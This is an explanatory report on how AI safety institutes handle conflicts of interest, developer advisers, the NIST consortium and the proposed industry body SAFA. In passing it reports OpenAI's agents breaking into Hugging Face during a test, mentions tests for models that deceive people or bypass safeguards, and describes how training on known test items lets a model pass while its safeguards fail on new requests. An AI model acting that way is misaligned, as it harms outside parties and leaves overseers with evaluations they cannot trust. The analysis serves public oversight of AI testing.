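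She has to disclose the shares, but disclosing them doesn't entitle her to run the test. An exemption for holdings of up to $15,000 applies only to publicly traded shares, and hers are worth twenty times as much. She can't sell the shares until they vest, so she has to renounce them or stay out of the evaluation until she has sold them. The centre could seek a waiver, but it would have to find that $300,000 was too little to be likely to affect her judgement.

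Even if she renounces them, she should normally stay out of matters in which her former employer is a party for a year after leaving it, unless the centre authorises her to take part. If the company had instead given her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning of her government job, another rule could keep her out for two years. While she still holds the shares, even testing a competitor's model could be a problem, because a bad result for the competitor might raise the value of her shares. Ethics officials would have to decide whether that effect was direct and predictable enough.

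Two years later, the developer offers her a job. She must stop working on its models once they begin discussing the job. After she leaves, she may never represent the company before the government on the specific evaluations she worked on. But she can accept the job, start the following week and advise her new colleagues privately, provided she does not disclose confidential information. The law also exempts some communications of scientific or technical information, which makes up much of an AI evaluator's expertise.

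In Britain she would declare the shares and agree similar limits with her managers. Her later job might need clearance, depending on her seniority and the work she had done. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* shows how officials weigh such a move, although Sunak was a former prime minister, not a civil servant. It notes that he had had no access to official information for 14 months, that the government had changed, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no specific information that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. It also accepts that it would be hard to show that everything he knew was out of date. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise the company on specific UK policy matters.

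AI changes quickly, so a former evaluator's knowledge of one model would lose much of its value within fourteen months. Her knowledge of how the institute designs its tests could last longer. A waiting period would therefore do more to protect secrets about current models than to stop a developer from preparing its next model for the institute's tests.

Government approval of an official's job with a developer may not end political objections to it. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a job at Anthropic while he was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder that also buys Anthropic's services. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had assessed the conflict and approved controls, and that Anthropic said he had no part in its commercial talks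 with the agency. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers how they had protected the agency's independence, and the committee's chair called the overlap a clear conflict of interest. Clifford then resigned as chair of the agency.

### What studies of the revolving door have found

Economists have tested in finance and patents, but not in AI, whether officials go easy on future employers. The closest parallel is *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016), a study of credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. It examined analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated, comparing each analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company, both earlier and as the move approached. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings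 but not those of the other companies they rated, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) also found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers, and the effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. These patents also received fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. An official may therefore favour an industry before any company has made her an offer, and a rule that applies only once job negotiations begin would not prevent this.

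Other officials become tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Their measures of toughness included the damages collected and whether the commission named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, apparently to show off their skill, though there were some signs of leniency in particular groups. These results show only an association, and ambitious lawyers may simply be both more aggressive and more likely to get good jobs.

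An AI evaluator who hopes to join a developer is more like the credit analyst than the lawyer, because the evaluator reports on the possible future employer. A law firm that defends companies against the commission has little reason to mind that a former prosecutor was tough. But developers also need people who can find dangerous faults before release, so they may value an evaluator who reports such faults to them privately. They have less reason to reward one who publishes them. The incentive to please a future employer is therefore likely to affect the wording and timing of public reports more than the testing itself.

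None of these studies supports a ban on hiring from developers. There are so few experts that even METR, the outside reviewer of the British institute's July incident, began inside the non-profit that Christiano founded. An institute that refused to hire anyone with such connections would have to rely more on what the companies told it, and fewer of its staff could tell when the companies were wrong. An institute with enough staff can hire a developer's former employee and have someone else evaluate that company's models. This is hardest for the smallest institutes, which also have the greatest need for outside expertise.

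## Developers as advisers: boards, consortia and working groups

Paul Christiano is the clearest known case of someone who formally advised a national institute while holding a position with a frontier developer. He was almost certainly still a senior technical adviser at the American centre when he became a director of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September 2026. Matt Clifford may be a second case, in Britain. Developers more often advise governments as members of large groups that also include universities, charities and other companies. Some of those groups advise departments that have no institute.

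### An adviser on a developer's board

Christiano advises a government institute that tests OpenAI's models, and he also helps supervise the people who make them. He had worked at the institute for about two years before he joined the board, so OpenAI did not place him there, and he does not represent the company in that role. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his government work has included evaluating frontier models, partly for capabilities that matter for national security, and finding ways to reduce the risks. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices throughout OpenAI.

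Most of what the public knows about the terms of his recusal comes from OpenAI's side. The foundation's announcement does not state the pay, hours or end date of the government post, or name the official who decides whether a matter is related to OpenAI. A statement from the centre would carry more weight, because the recusal exists to protect the government.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, said that Christiano's experience in government would strengthen the board's oversight. It probably will, since a director who has tested models for the government can ask OpenAI's staff better questions. But the knowledge of rivals' models he gained from that work remains a concern.

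One critic, commenting on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, took the appointment as a commitment not to speak frankly about AI companies. Christiano's first statement as a director criticised the industry and named OpenAI, which is early evidence against this. It is harder to know how frank he would be about a particular OpenAI model, and his recusal stops him from giving the government his view of any such model.

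### Britain's advisory board

The British institute has had an advisory board since it was a taskforce. Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that Ian Hogarth, the chair, had confirmed the first members. In mid-2026 AISI said the board consisted of leaders in national security and machine learning "such as Yoshua Bengio", the Canadian computer scientist, but named no other members.

Clifford was another member of the board. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists him as a member from 3 November 2023, gives the appointment as "ongoing" and calls him the institute's vice-chair. The department last updated the register in February 2025, so it does not show whether he was still on the board when he took his job at Anthropic in September 2026. Jade Leung became vice-chair at about the end of that month, which may mean that Clifford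 had already given up the title, but he could have lost it and stayed on the board.

If he stayed on the board, an Anthropic employee was advising the institute in the month that the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. There is no sign that he was involved in that decision. A current list of the board's members would show whether he stayed.

The register sets out detailed conditions for another of Clifford's roles, as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He could not make new investments in AI companies and had to stay out of all public procurement decisions. He also agreed to try to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than they were worth when he signed. For ten weeks after the appointment ended, he could not give investment advice to his own venture capital firm. According to the terms, the department did not expect his position at the institute to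 conflict with his job as adviser. The register contains no separate conditions for the advisory board.

Clifford declared shares in about forty companies, none of them a frontier developer, so anyone who checked his investments in early 2025 would have found no tie to Anthropic.

Hogarth's terms as chair were stricter about money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had him sell his shares in Anthropic at their June 2023 price, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he took office. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope and not to share what he learned as chair. These terms are on a government website, while the source for Christiano's recusal is the website of the company it concerns.

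### The consortium at NIST

Developers have a larger and more openly acknowledged role in the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST runs. NIST published the invitation in the Federal Register (2023), the American government's official journal, on 2 November 2023, and more than 600 organisations sent letters of interest. According to NIST, the consortium had more than 200 members by 8 February 2024.

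The list of founding members that NIST (2024) published that month includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also includes the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, a trade union institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the New York Public Library and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. Of the five companies that have since signed testing agreements with the centre, all but xAI were founding members of the group that helped it develop guidelines.

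The members are formally research partners because each signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. They contribute expertise, data, models or products. In practice, a company that helps develop a measurement method also gives its opinion of it, so research partners differ little from advisers.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the consortium had grown to about 280 members, but that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer's advice changed a guideline, or whether the members did much at all.

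On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims. The new name refers to NIST as a whole rather than to the safety institute. The consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and one of its purposes is to promote the use of American AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* listed Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members that spring, and NIST's April list included Anthropic and Amazon. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay.

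NIST's AI Consortium has six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards on how to test AI systems, which then go to standards organisations led by the private sector. A company could help to write a zero draft and later comment on the same text through a standards organisation. Another group develops templates for documenting models and data, and a third looks for gaps in the science of evaluation. The other three cover the assessment of AI's risks and impacts, weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, and chemical and biological security. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening.

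NIST screens applicants and accepts them on a first-come, first-served basis. This is simple and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't balance companies against other participants. The Center for Democracy and Technology, whose AI Governance Lab took part in the original consortium, had raised a related worry two years earlier in *Ensuring NIST’s AI Safety Institute Consortium Lives Up to its Potential*. It warned that organisations able to send several people to every discussion could crowd out public-interest groups, and that the process was open to "inadvertent capture by motivated interests".

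The amended agreement also limits what members may say about the consortium. They may publish one approved paragraph about their membership and share NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance. Some of these limits are reasonable, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement. But the restrictions cover much more than endorsements. A civil liberties group that thought developers had taken over its task group would need NIST's permission to say so in a newspaper.

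According to NIST, the complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes, is available to members.

### Advice to other parts of government

Some of the best-known advisory roles were formally separate from the institutes. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member AI board to recommend how to use AI safely in essential services. TRT World's *US sets up board to advise on safe, secure use of AI* reported that the board included the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

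The board also included representatives of chip makers, an airline and an arms manufacturer, as well as academics and the governor of Maryland. Several of these members were more likely to buy AI than to build it, and a buyer has reason to want strict tests. The chief executive of Delta Air Lines would bear some of the cost if an AI system grounded the airline's aircraft, so he and Sam Altman would not necessarily want the board to give the same advice. Still, the board advised the homeland security secretary and had no authority over how NIST's institute tested models.

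In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Trump administration was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to plan how the government would examine new models before release. One option was for the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence to oversee the reviews. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a group "co-designed with the companies being reviewed" would not be independent enough. She added that a review that could not block a release would not be meaningful oversight.

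Trump's June order assigned government agencies to design the process instead, though developers still help choose which partners receive a model early. The companies may have had more influence over the framework, but its text is confidential, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the companies asked for.

| Arrangement | Body advised | Developers' part | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
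| Christiano's advisory post | American institute | He has been an OpenAI Foundation director since September 2026 | A recusal notice from the foundation |
| British advisory board, from 2023 | British institute | Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026, possibly while still a member | One member's name on the institute's website; Clifford's 2025 register |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2024 | American institute | Five leading developers among more than 200 members | List of members |
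| NIST AI Consortium, 2026 | NIST as a whole | Developers among the members | Aims and task groups |
| Homeland Security AI board, 2024 | Department of Homeland Security | Chief executives among 22 members | Members and purpose |
| Executives' working group, considered in May 2026 | White House | Executives would have sat with officials | Press reports |

### How advice can change a result

Advisers can influence an evaluation before anyone chooses a test, by helping to decide which risks to test for. In 2024 CDT complained that the consortium's working groups seemed to concentrate on a few dangers, such as chemical and radiological weapons, and to neglect familiar problems such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. That emphasis could have come from officials as easily as from companies. Either way, it would suit a developer whose products discriminated every day but had never helped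 anyone build a weapon.

Developers' advice can also affect how a test is designed. For example, a developer may know that its model performs much better when it can keep notes between steps. If the developer tells the evaluators this, they will measure the model more accurately, but if it advises them to use a simpler set-up, they will underestimate the model and may never find out.

A small change in wording can matter most when it sets a threshold. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30 per cent of independent attempts, and evaluators give it ten attempts. One adviser proposes flagging any model that succeeds at least once, while another would flag only those that succeed at least six times.

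The chance that the model fails all ten attempts is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent, so the first rule flags it about 97 per cent of the time. The second rule flags it only if it succeeds six or more times, and the chances of those outcomes add up to about 5 per cent. The same model will therefore almost certainly fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

| Success rate per attempt | Flagged by "at least one in ten" | Flagged by "at least six in ten" |
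|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% of the time | Almost never |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A developer could make a reasonable case for the second rule. In nearly a fifth of tests, the first rule flags a model that succeeds only 2 per cent of the time, and a false alarm might delay a useful product for months. Whether a 2 per cent success rate is harmless depends on the task. An attacker who can easily try a hundred times has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred attempts is realistic for some cyberattacks but much less so for growing a dangerous virus, where each attempt may take weeks. The right threshold therefore depends on facts about attackers, which intelligence agencies are likely to know better than developers do.

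An adviser could get a similar effect by proposing fewer attempts, which would sound like a way to save money. With three attempts instead of ten, a model that succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts would meet the "at least one success" criterion only 66 per cent of the time.

In its first result on the British institute's cyber range, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which would have triggered the first rule but not the second. The institute reported the actual count, so readers could apply either rule.

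A company can also benefit from knowing about a test in advance, even if it never sees the questions and so cannot train a model on them. The consortium's group on chemical and biological security exists to share new approaches to evaluation, so its members may learn before other developers how the government is likely to measure those risks.

After the test, the institute has to interpret the result and decide what to publish. An adviser from the company might correctly point out that the simulated network had no defenders, but has less reason to mention that the model was still improving when the testers' budget ran out. The company may also ask the institute to delay publication while it fixes a weakness, and if nobody sets a date, the delay can last until the model is obsolete. Such advice and requests can do damage even when they are honest. An institute that hears only from the developer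 will tend to correct the errors that make a model look too dangerous and miss those that make it look too safe.

### What the advisory committee law requires

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get collective advice and at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. Such a committee needs a charter that states its purpose and a membership balanced in its points of view. A federal official has to approve its meetings. The agency must normally announce them in advance, open them to the public, keep minutes and make the committee's papers available. It may close a meeting, for example to protect classified information or trade secrets.

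These rules would answer several of the complaints about the NIST consortium. But the act has large gaps:

- It does not cover a single adviser, such as Christiano, because one person is not a committee.
- It does not cover a group made up only of federal officials, such as the Super Intelligence Force.
- It generally leaves out meetings at which people give their individual opinions or exchange information without advising as a group. An agency can meet ten chief executives together without creating a committee, provided it does not ask them for a joint recommendation.
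- The director of national intelligence and the Central Intelligence Agency are exempt. The homeland security secretary can also exempt committees that advise that department.

The consortium probably falls outside the act too, because its members sign contracts for joint research and its draft standards go to private organisations. A court might disagree if a task group began recommending policy to the government. The executives' working group would have been closer to the kind of body Congress meant the act to cover in 1972 if the executives had given their advice as a group.

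Even where the act applies, it does not keep interested companies out. Agencies distinguish between experts, who are supposed to give independent judgement, and representatives, who speak for an industry or another group. Experts usually count as temporary government employees, so they are subject to the criminal rule against working on matters that affect their own finances. Representatives generally are not, because they are openly there to defend a group's interests. A chief executive could therefore legally join a committee on AI testing as a representative of developers. Readers of the committee's advice would need to know which members were representatives.

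The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, has long carried out such checks. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) describes how the agency reviews committee members' statements for two kinds of financial conflict that could disqualify them. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *FDA Advisory Committees*, which called for more openness about how the FDA decides whether a member has a conflict.

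### Votes on American drug committees

The FDA's committees also provide some of the best evidence on whether ties to a company change advice. Their members, mostly academic experts, vote on questions about particular drugs that a company, called the sponsor, wants approved. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared the votes of members who had financial ties to the companies concerned with those of members who had none. She studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

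| Member's tie | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest only in the sponsor | 1.49 times as high | 0.03 |
| Interests in both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times as high | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times as high | 0.005 |

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so odds five times as high do not mean five times as many votes. If members without ties support the sponsor 60 per cent of the time (odds of 1.5), a member with an interest only in the sponsor would support it about 69 per cent of the time, and a member of the sponsor's advisory board about 88 per cent. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Judging by the p-values, the first and third results are unlikely to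 be due to chance, while the second could easily be.

Earlier studies had found no significant link. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) attributes the new result to a much larger set of votes. It reports that about half of the meetings had at least one member with a conflict, and that in the median meeting about 13 per cent of those present had one. The most common conflict was consulting for a company.

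The results are associations. Companies probably invite experts who already think well of their products onto their advisory boards, and those experts might have voted the same way without the invitation. This matters less to an institute that is only choosing its advisers. If people with a seat at one company tend to favour it, the institute has reason to be careful whether the seat or the favourable opinion came first.

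Christiano's position resembles the third group's because he advises the government and sits on one company's board. A director's tie is probably stronger than an outside adviser's, because a director has legal duties to the organisation. But the members Pham-Kanter studied voted on the sponsor's drugs, while Christiano has withdrawn from all model evaluations. Her results support that recusal but don't show how he would have behaved without it.

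The finding on members with several ties applies poorly to a consortium that includes every major AI developer. When two companies sell competing drugs, one may gain if the committee rejects the other's, so an expert with ties to both has competing incentives. AI developers compete too, but they may all prefer a high threshold or a short test. When they do, adding another developer increases the pressure for that outcome instead of offsetting it. An institute would get more balance from companies that buy AI and from people whom AI might harm.

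Balancing developers with outside members still requires checking those members' ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to conflicts among the people who represent patients and consumers on its committees. Some of these representatives are active in organisations that drug companies help to fund. A charity or private evaluator in the NIST consortium could also depend on a developer for grants or access to models, and the membership list would not show this.

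### Whether developers should advise at all

The best argument for taking developers' advice is that they know things nobody else does. Some of the strongest evidence for this comes from Hatheway, who wants more independence from them. She writes that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An institute that refused to listen to companies would lose the advice of most of the people who understand its subject.

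An institute can consult a developer without giving it a seat. It can send the developer written questions, publish them with the answers, and keep the developer out of the meeting where the institute chooses a threshold. This works well when the institute knows what to ask, but less well when the important fact is one that no official has thought of. Engineers on both sides value informal conversation for that reason, though these conversations go unrecorded unless someone writes them down.

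Advice is also linked to access. AISI says that its close work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models and lets it support their decisions about safety. The institute therefore advises companies as well as taking advice from them, and an institute that has helped a company design a safeguard may be reluctant to report that the safeguard fails. Britain's institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for years without either company having a known seat on its advisory board, so access evidently does not depend on giving developers a seat, although a company could in theory refuse to hand over models without one.

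Developers can also tell an institute when a proposed standard would not work. If a draft asks for a record of every document used to train a model, an engineer can explain which records exist and what it would cost to create the rest. Officials should hear this before they publish, but they should expect the cost estimate to be somewhat high and ask a university or a smaller company for a second estimate.

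Companies may ask for weak rules, which is the usual fear, but they may also ask for strict ones that hurt their rivals. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, as saying that many of the leading developers' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

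Suppose a standard required developers to cut off any customer who misused a model. OpenAI could comply easily because its customers use the model through its own computers, but a company that lets people download its model could not. The rule might still be right, since a dangerous model that nobody can switch off is a real problem. But an institute that heard about the problem only from OpenAI would struggle to tell how much of OpenAI's argument was about safety. Tom's Hardware reports the same doubt about OpenAI's support for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

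Smaller American companies face a simpler disadvantage because they have fewer people to run tests. A test that occupies ten specialists for a month would add little to a large developer's costs, but a start-up with twenty employees might have to stop all other work to run it. Consortium members that already run such tests may not notice the problem, and those that do have little commercial reason to mention it.

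Public trust suffers even when the advice is good, because outsiders cannot tell whether it is. Many members of the FDA's drug committees had conflicts of interest, but the agency kept records of each member's vote and declared interests, which allowed Pham-Kanter to look for bias. Nobody could repeat her study on the NIST consortium, because its published material does not show what any member proposed or whether NIST accepted it.

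## A standards body founded by the developers

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its standards would cover testing before release, the reporting of safety incidents, and the auditors who check developers' work. The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee it, but by September they intended to start without the government.

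### From Hassabis's essay to a plan without the government

A writer for Lawfare proposed in April that the US government supervise frontier AI through an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerages. Google adopted this structure in its own AI governance framework in June. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, brought the idea to a wider audience on 14 July.

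Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wanted the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as frontier-class, whether open or closed and wherever it was made. Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

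Industry would pay most of the body's costs. Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August but remains Google DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

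Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that also supervises FINRA. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) adds that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan. Trump had not yet reviewed it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's sources left open who would pay for the regulator and how the SEC would oversee AI companies.

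Officials drafted an executive order, but the government's plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved.

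### What is known about SAFA

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

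The three companies are not known to have confirmed a later report that SAFA formally launched in October. SAFA is also absent from the White House's account of its 3 December meeting with AI companies, as relayed in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, although that meeting was about the separate White House accord. As of early December 2026, SAFA is therefore best treated as a plan.

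Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. The planners had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself alongside the American centre.

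The companies had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, for chief executive. The shortlist for chair reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) states that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 reports that they had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

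Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. If Christiano accepted, he would have a role at the industry's standards body as well as his current roles at the American centre and the OpenAI Foundation. His recusal from model evaluations covers only his work for the government, so a new agreement would have to settle what he could do at SAFA.

Published accounts do not say who would pay for SAFA, though the founders are the most likely source. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected in the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The founders do not always act together on standards. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an international declaration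 in Paris in November that commits them to common technical standards and some independent testing, but Google did not.

### How FINRA works, and what SAFA would lack

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerages, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses professionals, and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Brokerages that deal with the public are generally required by law to be members, so they cannot avoid FINRA's rules by resigning. The SEC must approve most changes to those rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

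| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mainly members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry's | Independent majority | Not announced |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal government | None at first |
| Participation | Generally compulsory | Voluntary, later a condition of the US market | Undecided |
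| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not announced |

Supervision matters most, because FINRA's authority comes from the SEC. Kahn (2026) notes in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. The Super Intelligence Force could not take the SEC's place, because it has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Without a supervisor or compulsory membership, SAFA would be closer to a trade association than to FINRA.

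SAFA would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which has thousands and can therefore discipline one without endangering its budget. If SAFA's three founders shared the costs equally, any of them could take away a third of its income by leaving.

FINRA is an imperfect model. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though one consultancy counted at least 13 that qualified. The consultancy advises lawyers who bring investors' claims, which gives it a reason to find fault, but its complaint resembles Bennett's. If these critics are right, even a supervised body with a public majority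 on its board can be lenient with its members.

### Why the companies want it

The companies' first complaint was that the government had been making up its rules as it went along. After the export controls of June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call". With a published standard, a developer would at least know the requirements before spending months preparing a release.

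Some of SAFA's planners also think the American centre has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and ETV Bharat reports similar doubts about its technical expertise. With $10 million a year, the centre is certainly short of money, but that is an argument for funding more testing and does not settle who should write the tests. Congress could give the centre a larger budget, or fund it through a mandatory fee on developers, without giving the companies control over its work.

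Competition is a better argument for a joint body. Hassabis says developers are locked in a race and that progress is outpacing their understanding of the technology. A company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a common rule would delay both. However, competition law restricts agreements between rivals about when to release products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that the public might see them as "moat digging". Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the companies can't count on an exemption.

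Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei had favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a dangerous model from its first day. Anthropic is now helping to plan SAFA, a much weaker, self-regulatory body. It may see SAFA as the best arrangement available while neither Congress nor the White House acts.

### Meta's objection and the critics'

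Meta argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that no central body, public or private, should govern AI. Zuckerberg has said that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Huang likewise calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. Leaving safety to each company works reasonably well when an unsafe product harms the developer's own customers, who can leave, but less well when it harms strangers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

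The worry that SAFA would entrench its founders is harder to answer. SAFA would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and open-source developers might have little say in the choice. The founders could lower a threshold slightly to bring a rival's free model under rules the rival had not helped write. Meta has a commercial interest in preventing this, but so would any developer left out of the planning.

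Critics outside the industry mostly think the scheme would require too little of its members. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero and an adviser to the British institute, wanted Hassabis's proposal to include a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Kahn also quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who said that "self-regulation is not viable".

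Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers, who pay credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. That arrangement damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. One fault is that an issuer can switch to a more generous agency. If SAFA were the only body of its kind, a developer could not switch to another, but it could still choose the most lenient of SAFA's approved auditors. Under the White House accord, the companies aim to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, probably before SAFA has approved any.

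Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only the risks companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They want seats for public-interest organisations and protected funding for tests of privacy and other rights. SAFA's reported tasks include no such tests, and none of its six reported candidates comes from a consumer or civil rights group.

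### If the institute only adopted the companies' tests

If the American centre simply adopted tests written by SAFA, it would save money and could test more models. But it would also publish, under the government's name, results whose meaning the developers had largely decided. If SAFA had no test for a particular danger, the centre would have no result to publish about it, and its staff would gradually lose the skill needed to notice the omission.

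A model can also overfit, which means it learns to handle the test questions without becoming safer in general. In the earlier example of 500 requests and a 5 per cent limit on failures, suppose the developer has seen 400 of the requests and trained the model on them. Its safeguards now fail on only 4 of those 400, but on 20 of the 100 requests the developer has not seen. With 24 failures out of 500, or 4.8 per cent, the model passes, although its safeguards fail on a fifth of new requests.

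Hassabis recognises this danger. He would develop the first tests in consultation with the developers, but wants the standards body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies. An institute could do this from the start if it had its own test writers, even if it borrowed everything else. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, entirely from outside the industry. Companies' money would go to shared testing equipment and software.

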